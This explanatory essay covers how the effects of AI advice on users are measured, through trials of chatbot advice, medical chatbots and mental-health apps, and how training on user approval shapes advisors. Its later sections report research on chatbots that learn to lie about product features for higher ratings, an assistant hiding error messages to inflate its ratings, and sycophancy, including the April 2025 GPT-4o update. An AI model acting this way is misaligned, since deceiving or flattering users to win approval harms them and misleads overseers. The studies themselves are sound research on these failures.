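Uptake is the share of people who do what the advice recommends, including those who would do it unprompted. Suppose the chatbot recommends getting up at the same time every day, and 75 per cent of people do so with the advice and 15 per cent without it. If 56 per cent of the advised group and 50 per cent of the unadvised group sleep better, the effect of offering the advice is 6 percentage points. The offer changed the behaviour of 60 people in every 100, so if the whole benefit went to them, their chance of sleeping better rose by 6/0.60 = 10 percentage points.

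Angrist, Imbens and Rubin set out the conditions for this calculation in 1996. For advice, they amount to the following:

- Chance alone decides who receives the offer, and the offer changes what some people do.
- The offer affects the outcome only by changing whether people do the recommended thing.
- Nobody does the opposite of what they would have done, out of defiance.
- Offering advice to one person does not change what happens to another.

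The second condition is the hardest to satisfy when the advice comes in a conversation, because talking to a chatbot may comfort or worry a user whatever she does afterwards. If a pleasant conversation alone helped some people to sleep, the formula would wrongly count their improvement as an effect of getting up on time. The guilt that non-followers felt in the earlier example also violates this condition.

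Even when all the conditions hold, the 10 points apply only to the 60 per cent whose behaviour the offer changed. They don't measure the effect on the 15 per cent who would have got up on time anyway, or on the 25 per cent who ignored the advice and might have found it harder to follow or less useful. A company deciding whether to offer advice needs to know the effect of offering it, because the company cannot choose how many users will follow it.

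The two effects differ most when few people accept the offer. In a field study published in 2012, Bhattacharya, Hackethal and colleagues worked with a large German brokerage that offered unbiased investment advice to about 8,000 of its active customers. Only about 5 per cent accepted. They hardly followed the advice, and their portfolios did not become much more efficient. The customers who most needed advice were the least likely to obtain it, so comparing those who accepted with those who declined would have made the advice look better than it was. With so few accepting, even an extra 2 percentage points a year for each of them would have raised the average return of everyone who received the offer by only 0.1 percentage points.

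### A trial of personal advice from a chatbot

*People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) describes a large trial by the UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, that measured both whether people followed a chatbot's advice and how they felt later. It reports results for 2,302 adults recruited online to be broadly representative of the UK. They filled in questionnaires about their mood and well-being, and chose to answer questions about their health, career or relationships. They then talked for 20 minutes with GPT-4o, at the time one of the most widely used language models. About 95 per cent returned two to three weeks later.

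The researchers randomly assigned participants to nine groups. In eight of them, people discussed a personal problem in their chosen area. These groups covered every combination of three features: whether the model's instructions stressed safety, whether they asked for specific, practical advice, and whether the model had access to personal information about the participant. People in the ninth group, the control, discussed a hobby or interest.

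At the follow-up, 75.6 per cent of those who had discussed a problem said they had followed the advice, compared with 59.5 per cent of the hobby group. More than 60 per cent followed the advice even when the stakes were high. But those who had discussed a problem were no better off than those who had talked about a hobby. Luettgau and colleagues combined ten questionnaires into one well-being score. Immediately after the conversation, the change in this score was 0.09 lower in the advice groups than in the hobby group. By the follow-up, the difference was −0.02, with a 95 per cent interval from −0.07 to 0.04.

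Comparing only people within the advice groups would have given a very different impression, because those who followed the advice improved more than those who didn't and were much more likely to say that it had made them feel better. The same was true among people who had talked about hobbies.

| | Advice on a personal problem | Conversation about a hobby |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Said they followed the advice | 75.6% | 59.5% |
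| Followers' lead over non-followers in saying the advice made them feel better (five-point scale) | 1.00 | 0.98 |
| Followers' lead in well-being change, straight after the conversation | 0.05 | 0.13 |
| Followers' lead in well-being change, at follow-up | 0.11 | 0.17 |

This resembles the heart trial, where the men who took their placebo faithfully also did better. Luettgau and colleagues suggest that people who are ready to change their lives may be more inclined both to follow advice and to feel better. They also suggest that acting on almost any suggestion might be good for people, in which case the hobby group would have benefited from following theirs too. Under either explanation, the followers' improvement is not evidence that advice on personal problems helps more than suggestions about a hobby.

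Dividing the difference in well-being by the difference in uptake would be a mistake here, because the two uptake figures, 75.6 and 59.5 per cent, refer to different advice. People in one group may have started applying for jobs, while people in the hobby group bought watercolours. The formula requires the share of the hobby group who did what a chatbot would have told them to do about their own problem, and neither figure measures that.

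Personalisation comes closer to meeting the requirements, because it changed both adherence and well-being among people who all discussed their problems. When the model had access to a participant's personal information, adherence rose from 73.6 to 77.7 per cent, and well-being at follow-up was 0.05 higher. Dividing 0.05 by the rise in adherence (0.041) gives an effect of about 1.2 for each person who followed the advice because of personalisation, roughly eleven times the 0.11 gap between followers and non-followers. Both estimates are imprecise, but personalisation probably helped in other ways too, such as by improving the advice for people who would have followed it anyway. The researchers think personalisation may also have offset some of the discomfort of discussing a problem. The personalised groups still did no better than the hobby group.

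### How much the trial can establish

The main comparison is fairly precise. At the upper end of the interval, advice on a personal problem would have raised well-being by 0.04 more than a hobby conversation did. That is less than half the difference, within the advice groups, between people who followed the advice and people who didn't. A large advantage over hobby conversations is therefore unlikely, at least on this measure and over this period.

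Well-being may not be the right measure. The trial tested whether people felt better in general, regardless of what they had hoped to achieve. A user who asks how to request a pay rise may get the rise without feeling happier two weeks later, and by her own standard the advice has succeeded. Careers and relationships may also take longer than two or three weeks to change.

Participants reported their own adherence, so the figures may be too high. Some people may have forgotten what they did or said what they thought the researchers wanted to hear. Cheerful people may also be more likely to remember acting on advice, which alone would make followers look happier. The amount of advice may explain some of the difference in adherence between the two kinds of conversation. The chatbot made more suggestions in conversations about problems, and a user with ten suggestions can more easily find one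 that she followed.

Researchers who want better records of behaviour have to build them into the study. *When LLMs Can't Help* (2025) monitored participants in a seven-week trial of a nutrition chatbot through their food logs. Automated checks looked for incomplete or implausible entries each morning, and the chatbot sent reminders later in the day. Participants received weekly gift vouchers for taking part. The logs are more detailed than a single question after three weeks, but they are still self-reported. The reminders and vouchers may also make participants adhere more closely than ordinary users would.

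The advice was safer than in everyday use because an automated filter checked every reply and replaced any it judged harmful before the participant saw it. A later review found that 0.09 per cent of the model's messages were potentially harmful and that, without the filter, 22 participants would have seen at least one. About 6 to 8 per cent of participants in each group moved from below to above a clinical threshold for depression or anxiety, with no detectable difference between the groups. The trial found no sign that the average of zero hid serious harm to a few people. Luettgau and colleagues warn that the result does not extend to vulnerable people or to long periods of use.

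A single conversation may also be too short to help or harm anyone much. Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026), in *Tailored to you*, had 992 people discuss relationships with a language model on five consecutive days. Some models had access to earlier conversations or the participant's survey answers, while others had no personal information. Repeated use had more effect than personalisation on how competent and useful people found the AI and how close they felt to it, though personalisation did affect how receptive they were to advice. Five days were enough to change how people regarded an AI advisor, but the study was not designed to measure whether their relationships improved.

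Luettgau's team has since enlarged its trial to 6,474 UK adults and added two models, Llama 3.3 70B and Gemini 3 Pro. According to a Japanese news report (山下, 2026, *AIに人生相談、約8割が言われた通り行動 でも幸福度上がらず 英研究機関が6000人調査*), 74.6 to 79.3 per cent of those who discussed a problem said they had followed the advice, compared with 55.4 per cent of those who discussed a hobby. As before, there was no lasting difference in well-being between the groups, and followers in both groups improved. This makes it less likely that the first result was peculiar to GPT-4o. The larger trial is not an independent replication, because it is reported in a new version of the same paper and probably includes the first participants.

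### Compared with what?

The hobby group was an active control, meaning that its members also did something that might affect them. Without it, the researchers could have mistaken the pleasure of a friendly conversation for a benefit of the advice. *Increasing happiness through conversations with artificial intelligence* (Heffner, Qin and colleagues, 2025) shows that this is a real risk. In that study, 334 people talked to a chatbot about topics such as gratitude, guilt and depression, while 193 others wrote journal entries on the same topics. People were happier after talking to the chatbot, especially about unpleasant topics. Heffner's team measured happiness immediately afterwards, so the effect may have faded as quickly as it did in Luettgau's trial.

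A trial with an active control tests only whether advice helps more than the control does. If hobby conversations made people lastingly happier, advice that did equally well would appear to have no effect. In the institute's trial, well-being rose after the conversations and then returned to roughly where it had started, so it seems unlikely that both kinds of conversation had a large lasting benefit. But researchers would need a third group that talked to no chatbot to learn how well-being would have changed without one.

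Luettgau's trial compared two kinds of chatbot conversation, so it also could not detect harms common to both. In Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, 625 active ChatGPT users agreed to stop using AI assistants and were randomly assigned to do so for either one day or fourteen. Those who stopped for fourteen days became somewhat less lonely than the others, and the difference persisted two weeks after they resumed. They also met more people in person and spent more time socialising. Some described asking other people for help with tasks they would otherwise have given to an AI. Most participants used AI mainly for productivity, so the study does not isolate the effect of advice, but it suggests that a user who takes a problem to a chatbot may miss a conversation with a friend.

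### Good medical advice that does not reach the user

People in the AI Security Institute's trial followed advice and gained little from it. An Oxford study, *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Mahdi and colleagues, 2026), found that people can also fail to benefit from a chatbot that can answer correctly. The researchers gave 1,298 people in Britain medical scenarios, such as gallstones or bleeding around the brain. Participants had to name a condition that might explain the symptoms and choose what to do, from treating themselves at home to calling an ambulance. The researchers randomly assigned them to use GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or any source they preferred, which was usually an internet search.

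When given the full scenarios, the models identified a relevant condition about 95 per cent of the time. People using the same models did so about a third of the time and chose the right course of action less than half the time. They did no better than the control group on either task. Someone who had tested the models without users would have expected them to help a great deal.

The transcripts suggest that users left out details that mattered, so the models mentioned a relevant condition less often than when they had the whole scenario. The models still usually mentioned at least one, but users named one only about a third of the time, so many must have passed over a correct suggestion. CNA Lifestyle's *Health advice from AI chatbots is frequently wrong, study shows* reports that about half of the mistakes appeared to come from users. The woman with the sore calf knows that her leg is swollen,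 but she too may not mention it if she does not know that swelling matters.

Bean and colleagues measured the quality of decisions, not what happened to patients. A panel of doctors had decided the right course of action in advance, and participants imagined someone else's symptoms. A person in real pain might describe it more fully, or might panic. The models in the study are also out of date, and OpenAI told CNA Lifestyle that its newer ones are significantly better at health questions. But the older models could already identify most of the conditions, so more medical knowledge alone would probably not solve the problem. A model that asked about swelling unprompted might help more, and a trial with users could test that.

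### Two trials with positive results

Advice and support from AI can improve how people fare. The strongest evidence among these trials comes from Angelucci, Fábregas and Vazquez (2026), *The Well-Being Effects of Digital Mental Health Care*. They offered 1,964 women in Mexico with mild to severe psychological distress free access to Mindsurf, a mental health app. A randomly chosen half could use it immediately, for three or six months, while the rest had to wait six months. The app combines an AI chatbot with mood tracking and guided exercises. It draws on cognitive behavioural therapy, which teaches people to question unhelpful thoughts and take up activities that improve their mood.

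Over the six months, access to the app improved mental health by 0.29 standard deviations, an effect the researchers consider comparable to that of psychotherapy or medication. An improvement of that size would move an average woman from the middle of the group to above about 61 per cent of it. The women also slept better and missed less work. They were 35 per cent more likely to have seen a psychotherapist in the previous month, so the app did not replace psychotherapy. The extra therapy did not explain most of the gain.

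Offering the app had an effect of 0.29 standard deviations. In the first week, 82 per cent of the women with access used it. If the offer did nothing for women who never opened the app, and nobody in the waiting group got the full version elsewhere, the effect on users was at most 0.29/0.82, or about 0.35 standard deviations. It would be somewhat smaller if more women tried the app later.

Angelucci and colleagues conclude that "product use is an imperfect proxy for impact". Only 36 per cent of the women with access to the app were still active after two months and fewer than 10 per cent after six, yet the benefits lasted. At three months, the researchers again chose at random which women would keep access for another three months. The extension increased total use by 39 per cent but brought no further improvement. The women who improved most were not the heaviest users. The researchers suggest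 that women learned useful habits early and then no longer needed the app.

This is the reverse of the institute's trial, where adherence was high but the benefit was missing. It also shows why use of an advisor and adherence to its advice should be measured separately. Women in the group with access reported doing more of what the app recommends, such as breathing exercises and regular sleep routines, so many may still have been following the advice long after they stopped opening the app. An operator who saw only that usage was falling might have concluded that the product had failed.

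The evidence for students is weaker. Cachia, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *AI for Proactive Mental Health*, gave some of 486 American undergraduates access to Flourish, an app whose chatbot suggests activities such as journaling or complimenting a friend, and put the rest on a waiting list. Six weeks later, students with the app reported more positive feelings than those on the waiting list, by about a third of a standard deviation. Their loneliness, belonging, resilience and mindfulness also changed slightly more favorably. The app had no significant effect on depression, anxiety or stress.

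Most of these smaller effects were only just statistically significant, with p-values between 0.03 and 0.05, and the researchers tested many outcomes. Two of the researchers work for the company that makes the app, and a third advises it and owns shares. The study had no active control, and the researchers acknowledge that some of the benefit may have come simply from taking part in a programme. When they asked students what using the app was like, more than half described improvements in their well-being. But in Luettgau's trial, people who had talked about hobbies gave similar credit to the advice they followed.

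The Mexican trial also compared the app with waiting, so part of the app's effect could come from receiving attention or expecting to feel better. These are less likely to explain a benefit that lasted for months after most women had stopped using the app. Several other differences between the studies could explain why Luettgau's result was different. The women were in distress and had more room to improve than a cross-section of the British public. They used a product built around an established therapy for an average of 242 minutes, whereas the British participants had one 20-minute conversation with a general chatbot. No trial has varied these features one at a time, so we don't know which of them mattered.

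### Outcomes that nobody sees

Even a perfect trial cannot show whether following the advice was right for a particular person. If the traveller with the sore calf goes to the doctor, nobody will know what would have happened if she had stayed at home. Random assignment solves this problem for averages, because the group without advice shows how the advised group would have fared without it. The problem is harder when a decision also determines whether anyone can observe the outcome. A bank finds out whether an applicant repays only if it grants the loan, so it never learns which of the people it refused would have repaid.

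Ben-Michael, Imai and colleagues (2024), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, developed a way to compare human decisions with and without an algorithm's advice despite these missing outcomes. For each case, they randomly assign whether the human sees the algorithm's recommendation. The table shows how this would work for two groups of 1,000 loan applicants. Let $R$ be the unknown number in each group who would repay if the bank lent to everyone. Because applicants are assigned to the groups at random, $R$ is the same in both, apart from luck.

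| | Loan officers alone | Loan officers with advice |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Loans repaid | 510 | 590 |
| Loans not repaid | 90 | 110 |
| Applicants refused | 400 | 300 |
| Refused, but would have repaid | $R - 510$ | $R - 590$ |
| Total mistakes | $R - 420$ | $R - 480$ |

A mistake is either a loan to someone who does not repay or a refusal of someone who would have. Nobody can tell which refusals were mistaken, and $R$ is unknown, but it cancels out when we subtract the number of mistakes made with the advice from the number made without it. With the advice, the bank made 20 more bad loans but turned away 80 fewer good customers, so it made 60 fewer mistakes. If a bad loan costs more than four times as much as a lost customer, the advice made the bank worse off even though it reduced the number of mistakes.

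The method can also assess how the algorithm would perform alone, but less precisely. Suppose it would approve 700 of the applicants in the first group. The officers lent to 560 of these, of whom 500 repaid and 60 did not. They refused the other 140, so nobody knows how many of those would have repaid. The algorithm alone would make fewer mistakes than the officers alone if fewer than 80 of the 140 would have failed to repay, and more mistakes if more than 80 would have. The data therefore give a range for its performance instead of a single figure. Results from the second group can narrow the range, because officers who see the recommendations may lend to some people whom officers without them would refuse.

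Ben-Michael and colleagues applied the method to a trial in which a judge sometimes saw a risk assessment before deciding whether to require cash bail or release an arrested person without it. The recommendations did not make the judge's decisions more accurate, and the algorithm alone would generally have done worse than the judge. The method counts cash bail as correct if the person would have missed a court date or committed an offence without it, even if bail failed to prevent either. It therefore measures whether the judge required bail for the right people, not whether bail worked. The calculation assumes that showing the judge the assessment affected what happened to people only through the judge's decision.

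A trial of advice on saving and investing would have to last a lifetime, so Choukhmane, de Silva and colleagues (2026) used a simulation in *AI Financial Advice*. They asked a representative sample of adults to write their own requests for advice on spending and investing, and collected answers from language models such as GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash. They then calculated what would happen to people who followed this advice under realistic assumptions about jobs and markets. According to MIT Sloan, the simulated people asked for advice repeatedly between the ages of 22 and 89. The researchers repeated the exercise with carefully written requests that included full financial information, which helps to separate bad advice from advice that suffers because the user left something out, as in the Oxford study.

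In a simulation, the same person can follow the advice in one run and ignore it in another, so both outcomes are known. But the results are only as accurate as the assumptions about wages, taxes and share prices. They also describe someone who does everything the model recommends for 67 years, whereas the customers of the German brokerage hardly followed the advice they had asked for.

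## What happens when an AI advisor is trained on its users' approval?

Users can approve of advice that does them little lasting good, as many seem to have done in Luettgau and colleagues' trial. Such mistakes mislead a developer who measures approval about the quality of the advisor, and they also change the advice if the developer trains the advisor on that approval.

### How ratings become a training signal

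A language model first learns to predict text. Developers then train it further on people's judgements of its answers, a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In its basic form it has three steps:

1. The model writes two answers to the same request, and a rater picks the better one. The developer collects thousands of these choices.
2. The developer trains a second program, the reward model, to predict the raters' choices by giving each answer a score.
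3. The language model writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the language model so that high-scoring answers become more likely.

In the usual mathematical model of a rater, which Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, also use, the chance that she prefers answer A to answer B depends only on the difference between their scores, $R_A$ and $R_B$:

$$P(\text{A preferred to B}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(R_A - R_B)}}$$

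If raters choose answer A 73 per cent of the time, its score ends up 1 point above B's. If they choose it 88 per cent of the time, the lead is 2 points. The formula does not include the reasons for their choices, so an answer that wins 73 per cent of the time because it is more accurate gets the same lead as one that wins just as often because it is more flattering.

Training on approval does little harm for qualities that raters can see, such as clarity. But the value of advice depends mostly on what happens after the user acts on it. A rater who judges the advice immediately has to predict those consequences, largely from what the advisor has just told her. The advisor can therefore earn a better rating by improving the advice or by making her more hopeful about it, and the second is often easier.

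### Value in foresight and in hindsight

Liang and colleagues distinguish the foresight value of an interaction with an advisor from its hindsight value. The foresight value is what the user expects the consequences to be worth after the conversation, and the hindsight value is what they turn out to be worth.

Suppose a shopper needs a television with 8K resolution, but none of the three in the shop has it. Buying nothing is worth 0 to her, a suitable television at the lowest price is worth 1, and an unsuitable one is worth −1.

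| What the chatbot tells her | What she does | Foresight value | Hindsight value |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None of them has 8K (true) | Buys nothing | 0 | 0 |
| The cheapest one has 8K (false) | Buys it | 1 | −1 |

If she rates the chatbot before the television arrives, training favours the lie. If she rates it afterwards, training favours the truth.

Waiting for real outcomes is slow and lets people come to real harm. Liang and colleagues propose simulating the outcomes instead. After the user decides, a language model simulates what would probably happen next, and the rater sees the result before giving her rating. The simulator must not see the conversation, so that the chatbot's words can affect what the shopper buys but not how the purchase turns out in the simulation. A lie that leads to a bad purchase then counts against the chatbot.

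This is why the simulator need not be perfect. Suppose it wrongly reports 8K resolution in 20 per cent of cases. Lying then earns 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × (−1) = −0.6 on average, still less than the 0 for honesty, and the chatbot cannot improve that figure by praising the television more warmly. If the simulator were wrong more than half the time, lying would earn more than honesty. Keeping the simulator independent removes the reward for raising false hopes, but the chatbot can still learn the simulator's mistakes during training.

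A simulation also has to stop somewhere. Liang and colleagues prove that cutting it off after period $N$ can change the comparison between two advisors by at most

$$\frac{\gamma^{N+1} \times (\text{highest reward} - \text{lowest reward})}{1-\gamma}$$

where the rewards are those possible in one period and $\gamma$ is how much the user values a reward one period later relative to the same reward now. For someone with a yearly $\gamma$ of 0.9 and rewards between 0 and 1 a year, a lifetime is worth at most about 10 points. A simulation that covered only this year and the next ($N = 1$) could miss up to 8.1 of them. That hardly matters for a television, but it would for advice about a pension.

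### The shopping experiment

Liang and colleagues tested the idea with chatbots that advised shoppers. They generated sets of three products, each with a price and eight features, across ten categories such as televisions and laptops. The chatbot could see the whole table, while the shopper had to ask about the features. Each shopper had a requirement, such as 8K resolution, and could buy one product or nothing.

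A shopper's utility was 0 if she bought nothing and −1 if the product did not meet her requirement. Otherwise, it was the lowest price of any suitable product divided by the price she paid. For example, a shopper who spent $1,500 on a suitable television when the cheapest suitable one cost $1,000 would have a utility of 0.67.

The chatbots were Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B, two small models from Meta. A larger Meta model, Llama 3.1 70B, played the shoppers, rated the chatbots and simulated the outcomes. The researchers trained the chatbots with PPO, which follows the three steps of RLHF described above, and with DPO, which trains the chatbot directly on the raters' choices without a separate reward model. The table shows the results for Llama 2 7B, with ratings rescaled to run from −1 to 1.

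| Training method | When the shopper rated the chatbot | Average rating | Average utility |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PPO | Before the outcome | 0.97 | −0.71 |
| PPO | After a simulated outcome | 0.41 | 0.18 |
| PPO | After an outcome simulated by the chatbot's own, smaller model | 0.49 | 0.12 |
| DPO | Before the outcome | 0.95 | −0.51 |
| DPO | After a simulated outcome | 0.35 | 0.18 |

With immediate ratings, satisfaction rose during training while utility fell. An average utility of −0.71 means that at least 71 per cent of shoppers bought something unsuitable, because only an unsuitable purchase has negative utility. Like the customers of Erlei's profit-seeking sellers, they would have done better to buy nothing. But nobody had told this chatbot to sell anything. It learned to claim that products had features they lacked because shoppers rated it more highly when it did.

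Collecting ratings after a simulated outcome made utility positive, even when the small model ran the simulation. The same pattern appeared with chatbots that recommended restaurants and online courses.

The effects also spread beyond shopping. On one test of whether a model can recognise made-up answers to questions, Llama 3 8B was right 57 per cent of the time before this training. Its accuracy fell to 50 per cent, no better than guessing, after training on shoppers' immediate ratings, and was 58 per cent after training with hindsight.

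Two hundred people then took the shopper's place. Half used a chatbot trained on immediate ratings, and half used one trained with hindsight. They rated their chatbot from 1 to 5 after deciding what to buy. Buyers then learned whether the product met their requirement. Everyone gave a second rating, and buyers chose whether to keep the product.

| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained with hindsight |
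| --- | --- | --- |
| Rating before the outcome | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Average utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

A company comparing the two chatbots by their immediate ratings would have slightly preferred the one that misled its customers, though the ratings were almost the same.

It is uncertain how far these numbers apply to commercial chatbots. The models were small and are now old, and simulated shoppers supplied all the ratings used in training. The human participants could ask only about the required feature and the price. The researchers had assigned them the requirement, so they may have cared less about it than real buyers would. The experiment also shows the effect of training on satisfaction alone, whereas developers of large chatbots combine satisfaction with other signals.

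The outcome was also easy to simulate, because the product table showed whether a television had 8K resolution. For the traveller with the sore calf, a simulator would have to estimate how likely a clot was, which is what she asked the chatbot.

### Raters who see only part of what happened

Ratings given after the event can also mislead if the rater did not see everything the system did. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of an AI assistant that installs software and can hide error messages. Suppose a successful installation is worth 6 to the user, a failed one −5, and leaving the computer alone 0. If an error message appears, the rater gives the assistant −5. If no message appears, she cannot tell whether the assistant did nothing or hid a failure. If she puts the chance of a hidden failure at 10 per cent, she values a blank log at −0.5 on average,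 so hiding an error raises the assistant's rating by 4.5 points while leaving the user no better off.

Hiding errors also changes which installations seem worth attempting. Suppose one installation succeeds only a third of the time. Its true value is

$$\tfrac{1}{3} \times 6 + \tfrac{2}{3} \times (-5) = -1.33$$

so the assistant should leave the computer alone. With the errors hidden, the value that the rater sees is

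$$\tfrac{1}{3} \times 6 + \tfrac{2}{3} \times (-0.5) = 1.67$$

and training favours going ahead.

Lang and colleagues call this deceptive inflation, which occurs when a system leads raters to overestimate its performance more than the best possible system would. They also define overjustification, in which a system makes raters underestimate it less but leaves the user worse off. For example, the assistant might fill the log with needless detail to prove that its work succeeded. A mechanic would do something similar if he charged for an hour spent photographing a repair he knew was sound.

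They prove that a system trained on such ratings either ends up truly optimal or shows at least one of these failings. The proof assumes unlimited ratings, and that what the rater sees depends only on what happened, not on chance. It also assumes that raters usually prefer the result that seems better to them, though real people are less consistent than this.

The problem would disappear if the rater reasoned perfectly and knew exactly how the system behaved. If she knew that the assistant always attempted the installation and hid every error, she would read a blank log as a sign of failure. A developer who knows what raters will infer from each log can sometimes correct for the problem. In other cases, several sets of preferences would produce the same ratings, and more ratings would not help tell them apart. A similar problem can arise when a rater sees everything but does not understand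 it, as when weaker judges assess stronger systems.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-known case from a deployed system is an update to GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the update, which the company finished releasing on 25 April 2025 and began withdrawing three days later. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. Researchers call such excessive agreement or flattery sycophancy.

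OpenAI says it trains its models on several reward signals, including whether answers are correct, safe and liked by users. The update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users. The company believes that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

OpenAI's checks before release did not stop the update. Its automated tests generally had good results, but none of the tests it used to decide on releases measured sycophancy. It also gave the new version to a small group of users, who seemed to like it, judging by how their ratings, preferences and usage compared with those of other users. Some expert testers felt that something was slightly off, but OpenAI released the update because of the users' response. It later called this the wrong decision.

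The trial with users was a weak check on this fault. If training on ratings makes a model please people at their expense, a test that measures whether people are pleased will make the fault look like an improvement. The expert testers instead judged whether the model behaved as they thought it should.

The incident does not show how much of the harm came from the ratings. OpenAI changed several things at once, including how the model used its memory of earlier conversations, and described its diagnosis as an early assessment. It has not published an experiment that isolates the new signal. Still, OpenAI had earlier admitted that it "focused too much on short-term feedback" (quoted in Willison, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*).

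### Flattering advice about quarrels

The faulty update lasted only a few days, but milder flattery is common. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, measured how often 11 language models endorsed what a user had done or planned to do. On everyday requests for advice, people endorsed the user's action in 39 per cent of the replies that took a side, and the models did so 48 per cent more often. (The paper seems to mean percentage points, because it reports each model's difference from the human figure.)

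The researchers also tested the models on 2,000 posts from an online forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong. They chose only posts where the forum had judged the poster to be in the wrong, and the models sided with the poster in 51 per cent of cases. Any error on these posts favours the user, so the figure could result from poor moral judgement as well as flattery. The everyday requests are better evidence that the models generally favour the user.

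Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In two of them, participants imagined being the person in the wrong in one of these quarrels and read a reply that either endorsed or criticised their behaviour. In the third, they discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot for eight rounds. The table shows the estimated effect of a flattering advisor, compared with a critical one, on scales from 1 to 7.

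| | Imagined quarrel, tone also varied | Imagined quarrel, supposed source also varied | Participant's own conflict |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Felt in the right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willing to make amends | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |
| Rated quality of the reply | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
| Willing to ask again | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |

People rated the flattering advisor more highly and trusted it more. When participants wrote to the other person in the conflict, 75 per cent of those with a critical advisor apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50 per cent of those with a flattering one. The effect of flattery on their judgement did not differ significantly between warm and neutral tones, or between people who believed the reply came from an AI and those who did not, although people who believed it came from an AI rated it lower.

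Some participants described the flattering chatbot as objective or fair. Those who saw the advisor as more objective were also more affected by it. We would expect this if users cannot tell an advisor that has weighed the evidence from one that endorses whatever they say.

The experiments measured intentions and letters, not whether any relationship improved. There was a consensus about who was wrong in the imagined quarrels, but the researchers heard only one side of the real ones, and a participant who had been treated badly may have been right not to apologise. The experiments also had no neutral advisor, so the differences combine the effects of flattery and criticism. The researchers had tried neutral replies, but people often took them as approval.

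For a developer who trains on ratings, it doesn't matter how much of the effect came from flattery and how much from criticism. The advisor that endorsed the user got better ratings in all three experiments, including the two in which people generally agreed that the user was in the wrong.

### How users rate conversations that may harm them

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) looked for a similar pattern in real conversations with Claude, the chatbot made by Anthropic, where some of the researchers work. They searched for conversations that could lead users to form false beliefs, make value judgements that were not really their own, or act in ways that did not fit their values. They call this disempowerment potential. For example, a chatbot might confirm that a user's partner is manipulative after hearing one side of the story, or write a message to the partner that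 the user sends unchanged.

According to Anthropic, severe cases were rare in 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025. About 1 conversation in 1,300 had severe potential for false beliefs, 1 in 2,100 for distorted value judgements and 1 in 6,000 for distorted actions. Moderate cases were more common, especially in conversations about relationships and lifestyle, where about 8 per cent had moderate or severe potential for at least one of these.

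To see how users felt about such conversations, Sharma and colleagues classified more than 500,000 other conversations that users had rated thumbs-up or thumbs-down. They compared the share of thumbs-up ratings for such conversations with the average for all the rated ones.

| Type of distortion | Conversation could cause it | Signs that it had happened |
| --- | --- | --- |
| False beliefs | Above average | Above average |
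| Value judgements not the user's own | Above average | Below average |
| Actions that do not fit the user's values | Above average | Below average |

The ratings depended on what users had found out. Some people sent a partner or relative a message that Claude had drafted, regretted it, and told Claude so. People who had adopted a false belief mostly went on believing it, so the advice was still a credence good for them and they had no reason to complain.

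The low ratings in the right-hand column are weaker evidence than they look. The classifier could not observe users' values, so it relied partly on expressions of regret to decide that a harmful action had taken place. Users who have just expressed regret are likely to give a thumbs-down. The higher ratings for conversations that could cause harm do not have this problem, but they come only from users who chose to rate. They also do not show how the same users would have rated a more careful answer.

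A further test suggests that reward models do not simply reproduce these preferences. Sharma and colleagues wrote 360 requests designed to tempt a chatbot into disempowering answers and had Claude answer each one 32 times. They then took samples of increasing size from these answers and picked the one that a reward model scored highest. Picking from a larger sample has an effect similar to training harder on the reward model, so if the model gave higher scores to disempowering answers, they should have become more common as the sample grew. With a reward model trained to value helpful, honest and harmless answers, their share hardly changed. Training on this reward model would therefore probably not make the problem much worse, but it would not fix it. The researchers warn that the program that judged the answers was inconsistent, so the true effect may be smaller than measured.

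### What developers have changed

After withdrawing its update, OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process and to treat faults in a model's behaviour as grounds for blocking a release, even when trial users like the new version. It also said it would give more weight to expert testers' impressions. OpenAI's earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, said the company was refining its training methods and the standing instructions it gives the model, to steer the model away from flattery.

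Developers in general now rely less on ratings alone. Sharma and colleagues write that training often includes examples generated from a written description of how the model should behave, though human feedback is still central. Developers can use such a description to train a model to disagree with users when they are wrong, which users' ratings often don't encourage. This also shifts some control over what counts as good advice from users to developers.

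Anthropic reports that sycophancy has declined across generations of its models but has not disappeared. Over roughly the same period, from late 2024 to late 2025, a growing share of the conversations that users rated had moderate or severe disempowerment potential. The two trends are compatible, because users may have begun to bring more personal problems to Claude, or different users may have begun to rate it. Anthropic also notes that its safeguards mostly examine one exchange at a time, so they can miss a user who hands over one decision after another. It suggests studying patterns across a user's conversations and teaching users to notice when they are giving up their own judgement.

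The companies reported this progress themselves. Cheng and colleagues doubt that developers will solve the problem on their own, because users return to the models that flatter them. They propose that regulators require sycophancy tests before a model is released.

### What approval can still show

Ratings are still useful. As OpenAI points out, a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong. The user knows better than anyone whether a reply answered her question, whether she could understand it and whether it treated her with respect. Studies of outcomes often miss these things. A trial that measured only whether patients recovered would not show that a chatbot had frightened them unnecessarily, but the patients might well have given it a bad rating for doing so. Ratings can also reveal a broken feature long before a trial could produce results.

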